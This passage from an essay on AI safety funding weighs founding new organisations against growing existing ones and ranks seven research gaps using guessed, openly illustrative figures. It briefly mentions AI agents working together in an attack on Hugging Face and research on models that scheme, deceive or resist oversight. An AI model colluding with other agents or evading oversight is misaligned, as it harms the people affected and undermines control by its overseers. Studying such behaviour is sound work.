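- **There are too few good research plans.** A new team can repeat or extend other people's work while it learns to plan its own.
- **There are too few mentors.** Many people could learn to mentor if they had somewhere to do it, and some have managed teams in other fields.
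- **There are too few people to run offices and finances.** He had worried about this before starting Apollo, but found plenty of good candidates.
- **A new organisation might speed up dangerous AI.** Funders can choose leaders with a record of caring about safety, and a group with less than about $50 million probably can't train a model close to the frontier.
- **A few exceptional people do most of the valuable work.** Nobody can reliably pick them out in advance, and they achieve more with a team around them.

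The answer about speeding up AI has weakened the most over time, because a small company can now help developers a great deal by selling them training material. The answer about mentors is incomplete. People can learn to mentor on the job, but if a dozen new organisations rely on this at once, their staff will get a lot of poor advice while the mentors learn.

Readers raised other difficulties. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, said she was the only person there who worked mainly on grants for technical research. The funder also set a higher bar for helping someone start an organisation than for giving the same person a training grant, because seed money for inexperienced founders often led to complications. Another reader worried that more organisations meant more places where dangerous information could leak or somebody could act rashly. He wanted new teams to work under the control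 of established ones.

But established organisations can't simply keep hiring. According to a reader who had asked several of them, large groups are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one project's mistakes can damage the reputation of the rest. Redwood tried to grow fairly quickly but by 2023 had decided to shrink. It has since won two large grants to expand, so an early failure to grow needn't be permanent.

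Founders get more help now than they did in 2023. Hobbhahn wanted a standard guide for them, and *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* (Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues, 2026) announced a page that lists incubators, investors, and sponsors that can handle a new group's money and paperwork. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) credits the incubator Halcyon Futures with helping to launch AVERI, Transluce and Goodfire.

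Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, thinks the field still turns away too many people. He wants it to grow 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, but estimates that the number of researchers grows by only 25 per cent a year. At that rate, the field would be six times larger by then. A tenfold increase would need growth of 33 per cent a year. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025.

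The falling acceptance rate shows that more people want to join, but not that more of them are suitable. One critic of Kidd's post claimed that the typical MATS participant had got worse, and that half could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disputed this and said that measures of technical ability had risen. Both could be partly right, since a programme can attract better engineers who think less about the purpose of their work. AI agents can also run many experiments now, which they couldn't in 2023. A funder who relies on Hobbhahn's argument today should therefore ask what the rejected applicants can do that an experienced researcher with several agents can't.

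### Resolution's case for one large organisation

Hobbhahn wanted many small teams, partly because they could employ junior people, whereas Resolution's founders wanted one large organisation, mainly to bring experienced people together. The founders gave that reason while raising money, so they had an interest in arguing for a large one.

They expect researchers in different fields to benefit from each other's ideas. Learning theory, for instance, might show whether training can produce the honest debaters that a proof relies on. If separate organisations exchanged ideas every six months and superintelligence arrived in three years, they would have six chances to build on each other's work. People in the same building could have that many in a few weeks.

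They also think developers may refuse to share their newest models with a group that has weak security. Good security has large fixed costs, so several research programmes can save money by sharing it. If adequate security cost $5 million a year for any group of up to 60 people, five groups of 12 would spend $25 million, while one group of 60 would spend $5 million. At AVERI's planned cost per person, the $20 million saved would employ about 43 more people. But a single break-in could then expose all five programmes.

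A large organisation is also easier for donors to fund, because a busy funder can investigate one organisation instead of five separate teams. Resolution aimed to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and Coefficient Giving approved slightly more. Funding one organisation concentrates the risk of poor leadership, however. Resolution plans to reduce that risk by giving its research directors a good deal of freedom over their projects, hiring and team culture.

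Resolution's founders considered joining a developer, which would have made access and security easier. They decided against it because they wanted to be free to say so loudly if they found that alignment is much harder than developers assume. They also thought that safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches. But they still want access to unreleased models, which a developer could withdraw after an unwelcome announcement. Resolution will be much freer to speak if it can do most of its work on models that anyone can download.

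Resolution admits that it may make another shortage worse. Few researchers have enough experience to help found an organisation, and Resolution is competing with other new groups to recruit them. It also doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, so it won't employ many of the applicants Hobbhahn was worried about. It may pass some of its money to smaller groups and has promised to recommend them to funders. That would help groups that already have a founder, but it wouldn't replace the potential founders Resolution had hired.

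### What is scarce now

Money has become much easier to find. If Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety pass $1 billion this year, as it expects, they will have grown about sixfold in two years. It still plans to turn down many good proposals, but says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

Much more money may follow. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that wealth from AI companies, mostly Anthropic and OpenAI, would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would spend $37 billion annually, which Berger told Smith would be like having four or five more Gates Foundations.

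Anthropic has since listed its shares. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of theirs, which KSL values at $112 billion at the listing price. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* repeats TechCrunch's estimates of $80 billion for a new company fund, $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in matching gifts from Anthropic. Some of these pledges may overlap with the founders' promise, so adding the $112 billion to the $156 billion could count some money twice.

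So far, donors have earmarked little of this money for AI safety. Anthropic wholly owns the new fund, and the company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives the effects of AI on workers as an example of what the fund might support. The OpenAI Foundation includes "AI resilience" among its three initial programmes, but it also supports much else. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 groups working on community services, the arts and local journalism. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, so a founder starting this winter should count only on funders who are already making grants.

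Someone also has to decide where the money goes. In May, Coefficient Giving told prospective grantmakers that each would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At those rates, directing $1 billion a year would take 10 to 33 grantmakers. Suppose Anthropic's staff pledges and matching gifts reach $76 billion, donors give away a tenth of that each year, and a tenth of what they give goes to AI safety. Directing that money would take another 8 to 25 grantmakers.

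One critic was unconvinced, naming five established groups that could absorb more money and pointing out that temporary grantmakers at the Survival and Flourishing Fund distribute millions after a month or two of work. Coefficient Giving replied that good groups can lack money for several reasons, for example because they are looking for other donors or waiting for a grantmaker to review them. The shortage of grantmakers affects new organisations most because they take the most staff time to set up. A founder who arrives with a team and a detailed plan therefore saves the funder a lot of work.

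Each of these appeals describes the people it is meant to recruit as the scarcest. Coefficient Giving called grantmakers the bottleneck when it was hiring them. On its page for founders, it says that "top talent is the bottleneck". Kidd, who trains researchers, says the bottleneck is founders and training programmes. They could all be right, because founders, senior researchers and many grantmakers come from the same small group of experienced people. A funder who hires someone from this group as a grantmaker may lose a good founder.

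Anthropic's listing might ease this shortage. Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of frontier developers could do more good by starting their own projects. Once they can sell their shares, some will be rich enough to do so without a large salary. They should sell all their shares before assessing any developer, but they could start work on security or alignment before selling.

### Choosing a remedy

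The best reason to found a new organisation is that existing ones can't do the work because of their ties or the way they operate. A group that earns most of its income from developers, for example, would be a poor choice to investigate them, however quickly it could grow. If an existing group is independent enough and has a manager with time to spare, enlarging it will usually be faster.

A small team can also start without becoming a separate legal body. A sponsor could handle the money and paperwork, so the team could find out whether anybody wanted its work before it needed a board and an office. Hobbhahn suggests that two to five people work together for about six months, then split up if it isn't going well. He thought funders should offer such teams $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, or $0.5 million to $1.5 million for five people. Project Tailwind's grants of up to $2 million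 for developing an idea would cover that.

### How new organisations fail

An organisation can produce good work that nobody uses. Resolution's founders think no existing alignment-theory non-profit has yet changed how developers train their most capable models. Research can take years to have an effect, so this doesn't mean those groups have failed. Assessors should be able to find users sooner. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* says the companies promised that a board committee would receive reports from outside evaluators. If, after six months, the organisation can't name anyone who has asked for a draft or changed a plan because of one, it should talk to its intended users before it hires anyone else.

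An organisation that depends on one funder can fail quickly. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its charitable fund collapsed in 2022, and Cotra spent her first few months at Open Philanthropy's technical programme mostly assessing people who had lost the fund's support. KSL quotes the head of an animal charity as saying that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. An organisation is at risk if it couldn't cut its budget fast enough to survive losing its largest donor.

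Having several funders gives an organisation little protection if they all own shares in the same companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely frontier developers are to lose, say, 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person he consulted said Claude had estimated 10 per cent, but would have guessed higher. If 70 per cent of an organisation's income came from donors whose wealth was in AI shares, and their giving fell in proportion, such a crash would cut its income by 56 per cent. A reserve that doesn't depend on AI shares would give it time to find other donors.

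A shared funder also gives opponents a way to attack the organisation's independence. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* uses funding links, past jobs and political donations to portray several safety groups as parts of a planned campaign. It includes METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack in that campaign. A shared donor doesn't show that anyone influenced the findings, but an assessor can answer such claims more easily if it has published its funding and grant terms.

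Duplication is harder to document, since neither group has much reason to advertise it. An early sign is that users can't explain why they would choose one group over the other. But duplication isn't always wasteful, because a second assessor that gathers its own evidence can catch the first one's mistakes. A second database that copies the same newspaper reports as the first adds much less.

Losing staff can be worse for a small organisation than losing money. Hobbhahn acknowledged that developers could probably hire anyone they wanted from a new group, because they offer more pay, status and computing power. Other organisations compete for staff too. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, hired a senior member of Coefficient Giving's staff to lead its work on disease. The first sign of trouble may be that candidates keep rejecting offers because of pay, or that only one employee knows how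 to deal with an important developer. Coefficient Giving now encourages the groups it funds to ask for money for higher salaries.

An organisation can also drift towards what AI developers want. Hobbhahn's example is OpenAI, which received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy and then became a leading developer of the technology its funder was worried about. More recently, Kidd named Mechanize and Calaveras as two start-ups from the AI safety community that make AI training data, and contrasted them with about 150 organisations that he thinks promote safety. A critic replied that making training data had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would follow within two years. A founder could watch for this drift by recording who suggested and who paid for each new project, because an organisation has become a contractor if developers do both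 for most of its projects.

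## The gaps compared, with a worked ranking

Suppose a funder can spend $5 million a year on one new organisation and is deciding which gap it should fill. At the cost per person that AVERI planned, that would pay for about 11 people. The two-year total is $10 million, the same sum that O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to consider in *Expert Survey* when they rated areas of AI safety research.

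The scores below are illustrative. They come from applying the framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness, with its corrections for delay and replacement, to numbers that are mostly guesses. They are mainly useful for showing which guesses matter to the ranking.

### The inputs

S marks an entry that rests on a published source, and E marks the author's estimate.

| Gap | Importance (points) | Solved by doubling resources | Resources a year | Months until useful | Chance someone else fills it | Main possible harm |
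|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment | 4,000 E | 10% E | $80m E | 12 E | 70% E | False reassurance S |
| Alignment of far more capable systems | 10,000 E | 4% E | $70m S | 18 E | 50% E | Takes experienced people from other teams S |
| Security against model theft | 4,000 E | 5% E | $200m E | 18 E | 70% E | Makes misuse harder to notice E |
| Incident investigation | 1,000 E | 10% E | $10m E | 12 E | 60% E | Developers record fewer near misses E |
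| Misbehaviour by agents in use | 2,000 E | 10% E | $50m E | 12 E | 60% E | Surveillance of users S |
| Treaty verification | 2,000 E | 4% E | $15m E | 24 E | 30% E | A check that one side can fool E |
| Model specifications | 1,000 E | 5% E | $10m E | 6 E | 50% E | Lends credit to rules a developer ignores E |

Importance is the amount of serious risk that filling a gap completely would remove if the other gaps stayed as they are. Alignment is set at 10,000 points, and the other gaps are scored relative to it. Treaty verification gets 2,000 because it might be worth as much as alignment if governments wanted a treaty, but there is only an estimated 20 per cent chance that they will. Assessment gets 4,000 because developers can still ignore most findings.

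Only four of the 42 entries are sourced. The $70 million figure for alignment comes from spreading roughly $200 million of recent grants over three years. Critics of evaluation warn that it can give false reassurance. Resolution admits that it competes for experienced researchers. Some of the specialists who responded to O'Brien and colleagues worried that tools for monitoring agents overlap with surveillance.

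### Three scenarios

The score for an extra $5 million a year is:

importance × share solved by doubling × ($5m ÷ resources) × (months of difference ÷ months in the scenario)

The months of difference run from when the organisation becomes useful until the end of the scenario, or for only 12 months if somebody else fills the gap. The score uses the average of these two figures, weighted by the probability of each case.

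The scenarios change some of the inputs:

- **Transformative AI within three years.** This uses the table as it stands, over 36 months.
- **Transformative AI within fifteen years.** This runs for 180 months. Tractability doubles for alignment, security and treaties, because slow research and negotiations have time to finish. The chance that nobody else fills a gap halves everywhere.
- **Alignment much harder than developers expect.** This also runs for 36 months. Alignment's importance rises to 15,000 because developers would solve less of the problem themselves, but doubling its resources solves only 1 per cent. Importance triples for treaties, since governments would have more reason to want one. It rises by half for assessment, security and agents in use, and halves for specifications, which a model with the wrong aims might ignore.

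Here is the full arithmetic for assessment and alignment:

| Scenario and gap | Points per doubling | Value before corrections | Months of difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, assessment | 4,000 × 10% = 400 | 400 × 5/80 = 25.0 | 0.3 × 24 + 0.7 × 12 = 15.6 of 36 | 10.8 |
| Three years, alignment | 10,000 × 4% = 400 | 400 × 5/70 = 28.6 | 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 12 = 15 of 36 | 11.9 |
| Fifteen years, assessment | 4,000 × 10% = 400 | 400 × 5/80 = 25.0 | 0.15 × 168 + 0.85 × 12 = 35.4 of 180 | 4.9 |
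| Fifteen years, alignment | 10,000 × 8% = 800 | 800 × 5/70 = 57.1 | 0.25 × 162 + 0.75 × 12 = 49.5 of 180 | 15.7 |
| Harder alignment, assessment | 6,000 × 10% = 600 | 600 × 5/80 = 37.5 | 15.6 of 36 | 16.3 |
| Harder alignment, alignment | 15,000 × 1% = 150 | 150 × 5/70 = 10.7 | 15 of 36 | 4.5 |

The same calculation for all seven gaps gives these scores, with ranks in brackets:

| Gap | Three years | Fifteen years | Alignment much harder |
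|---|---|---|---|
| Incident investigation | 23.3 (1) | 12.0 (3) | 23.3 (2) |
| Model specifications | 14.6 (2) | 7.3 (4) | 7.3 (5) |
| Alignment of far more capable systems | 11.9 (3) | 15.7 (2) | 4.5 (6) |
| Independent assessment | 10.8 (4) | 4.9 (5) | 16.3 (3) |
| Misbehaviour by agents in use | 9.3 (5) | 4.8 (6) | 14.0 (4) |
| Treaty verification | 8.9 (6) | 18.5 (1) | 26.7 (1) |
| Security against model theft | 1.9 (7) | 1.9 (7) | 2.9 (7) |

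Readers can compare scores within a column but not between columns, because spending $5 million a year for fifteen years costs five times as much as spending it for three.

Incident investigation does well because so little money goes to it. Solving it would be worth only a tenth as much as solving alignment, but $5 million is half of its estimated budget. Specifications benefit in the same way, though a team of four or five would cost only about $2 million a year, leaving the funder with $3 million. Treaty verification is slow to become useful and unlikely to attract a rival, so it is a poor choice if there are only three years left but a good one if there are fifteen.

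Alignment does worst in the scenario where alignment is hardest, because the scenario assumes that the problem is hard for everyone and so extra money achieves little. But perhaps only the developers' present methods fail, and theoretical work still has a fair chance. If doubling alignment's resources still solved 4 per cent of the problem, it would score 17.9 and rank third. Above about 6 per cent, it would rank first. So a funder who is pessimistic about alignment also needs an opinion about whose methods will fail.

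Funders can also prepare for more than one scenario. In 2025, Coefficient Giving set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of arrival dates.

None of these rankings is reliable. With guesses as rough as those in the earlier example, a comparison of two gaps is typically wrong by a factor of about 15, while the best and worst scores in the three-year column differ by a factor of only 12. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that incident investigation truly ranks above alignment is roughly 60 per cent, and the chance that it ranks above security is about 80 per cent.

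### What would change the order

Resolution's $160 million grant, spread over three years, is about $53 million a year. Without it, alignment would have about $17 million a year and a score of 49 in the three-year scenario, more than twice the score of any other gap. The grant therefore lowered the value of the next alignment organisation by about three-quarters.

The score for a second organisation could fall much further. Resolution is preparing to raise at least $1 billion if it can show that automated research works. If it had that much to spend over three years, the score would drop to 2.4, just above the score for security. Resolution also says that some other alignment-theory organisations it is talking to haven't been announced yet, so the 50 per cent chance that someone else will fill the gap may be too low.

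A second organisation would be worth more if it did something Resolution neglects. Suppose one approach, such as heuristic arguments, accounts for a fifth of alignment's importance but gets a tenth of the money. It would score 23.8, ranking above incident investigation.

Suppose a binding audit law made developers act on three times as many of an assessor's findings. Assessment's importance would triple to 12,000, and its three-year score would rise from 10.8 to 32.5, putting it first. Slightly more than doubling its present importance would be enough to bring it level with incident investigation.

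But a law that requires audits also creates paying customers. If spending on assessment tripled as well, the score would go back to 10.8. If the new demand also raised the chance of a rival to 90 per cent, the score would fall to 9.2. So a law could make assessment three times as valuable to society and still slightly weaken the case for one more assessor.

This depends on whether the money can buy more testers. If the same few people charged higher fees, the amount of assessment would hardly grow. In that case, an organisation would get most of the threefold gain by training new testers, and very little of it by hiring existing ones from METR.

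False reassurance can also lower the score for assessment. If one in five assessments misled people, and each misleading one did as much harm as a sound one did good, the three-year score would fall to 6.5, or to zero if half of them misled people.

Incident investigation ranks first over three years only if existing spending really is about $10 million. Some assessors also investigate incidents, and if their work brought the total to $16 million, specifications would tie with it. A federal investigation board would affect the ranking more. If Congress created one and, by the time a private body was ready, it already covered half of the incidents that body could usefully investigate, the score would halve to 11.7 and incident investigation would drop to third place. If the board arrived a year later, the score would fall only to 20.

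Security comes last partly because its $200 million budget includes an estimate of what developers spend on protecting their models. If only $20 million of that went to defences useful to the whole industry, and a new organisation worked on those, security would score 19.2, enough for second place over three years. Increasing the importance given to theft would make much less difference, since it would have to rise twelvefold for security to come first on the present budget.

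If a treaty verification team could do useful work after 12 months instead of 24, its three-year score would rise from 8.9 to 15.1, moving it from sixth place to second. A contest to find hidden training runs might produce useful work that soon, but only if governments cared about the result.

A fall in AI companies' value could change every budget at once. According to TNW, the money for independent scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly depends on how investors value the companies. If a crash cut alignment's budget by 56 per cent, as in the earlier example of an organisation that relies on donors with AI shares, the next $5 million would score 27 instead of 12. That would favour a funder whose money was invested outside AI. However, one commenter on Chen's questions thought that funding might be worth much less in that world. If a crash also slowed AI progress, the fifteen-year column would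 become the better guide.

### What other people put first

The closest published comparison is the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 replied. Respondents rated only areas they knew. For each area, they scored from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied each area's two average scores.

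The table gives the top five areas, followed by two that rated well for importance but poorly for tractability:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 |
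| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.1 |
| Protecting model weights and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 |
| Finding out what a model knows but doesn't report | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 |

Both comparisons rank security low because $10 million won't fund much of it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years instead. Their respondents also anticipated the danger from groups of agents, placing every area of research on them in the top 30 more than a year before OpenAI's agents worked together against Hugging Face.

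Evaluation does much better in the survey than in the scores above, partly because the survey's questions were about research into better tests, whereas another assessor might spend most of its time running existing ones. The survey also predates most of the funding. Five respondents said a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle, but METR now has plenty of money and still struggles to hire. A scale from 1 to 5 also hides large differences. The top area's product is less than one and a half times that of protecting weights, whereas the importance estimates above differ by up to a factor of ten.

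Theory came near the bottom of the survey. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a two-year limit counts against slow research, so theory's low ranking isn't evidence about the fifteen-year scenario. The rankings also depend on few answers, with only three people rating the importance of the top area. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", it would have come sixth. The list of 15 most promising areas was supposed to include only those averaging at least 4 on both importance and tractability, but two fall short on tractability.

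*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is the main statement of priorities from that year, but it is an agreed text and does not rank its priorities. It drew on a meeting in May and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It gives special urgency to preventing and surviving misuse, making openly published models safer, and testing and controlling models that resist oversight. It also lists needs that recur in every area, including secure access for outside assessors, shared reporting of incidents, and hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments.

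Those recurring needs match three of the seven gaps, two of which score well. But Casper and Mindermann sought points of agreement among a group that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, and they left out policy research. Such a process favours work that no participant minds sharing. It also leaves out how much money each area already has, so a funder can't learn from it where the next $5 million would do the most good. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which is a reason to investigate incidents and check what developers do, as well as to invent better tests.

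Larger surveys of people's concerns about AI could change the importance column, but they don't cover tractability or existing budgets. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether the public debate and companies' priorities reflected their opinions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* collects the judgements of more than 270 experts on how severe different harms could be between 2025 and 2030. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 72 per cent of national security professionals put deliberate misuse, such as creating biological or cyber weapons, among their top three concerns.

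Dickens reviewed 34 areas and 77 organisations, and his first key finding is that advocacy for putting AI policies into practice is neglected. Advocacy isn't one of the seven gaps, but it affects them. For example, a campaign that won a binding audit law could raise the value of assessment more than another assessor would.

Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance work covers topics including model security, incident reporting, third-party audits and international governance, but the funder's largest AI safety grant went to alignment. Before the grant, alignment had by far the highest score in the three-year scenario, which supports that choice. It dropped to third because Coefficient Giving paid for so much of the work.
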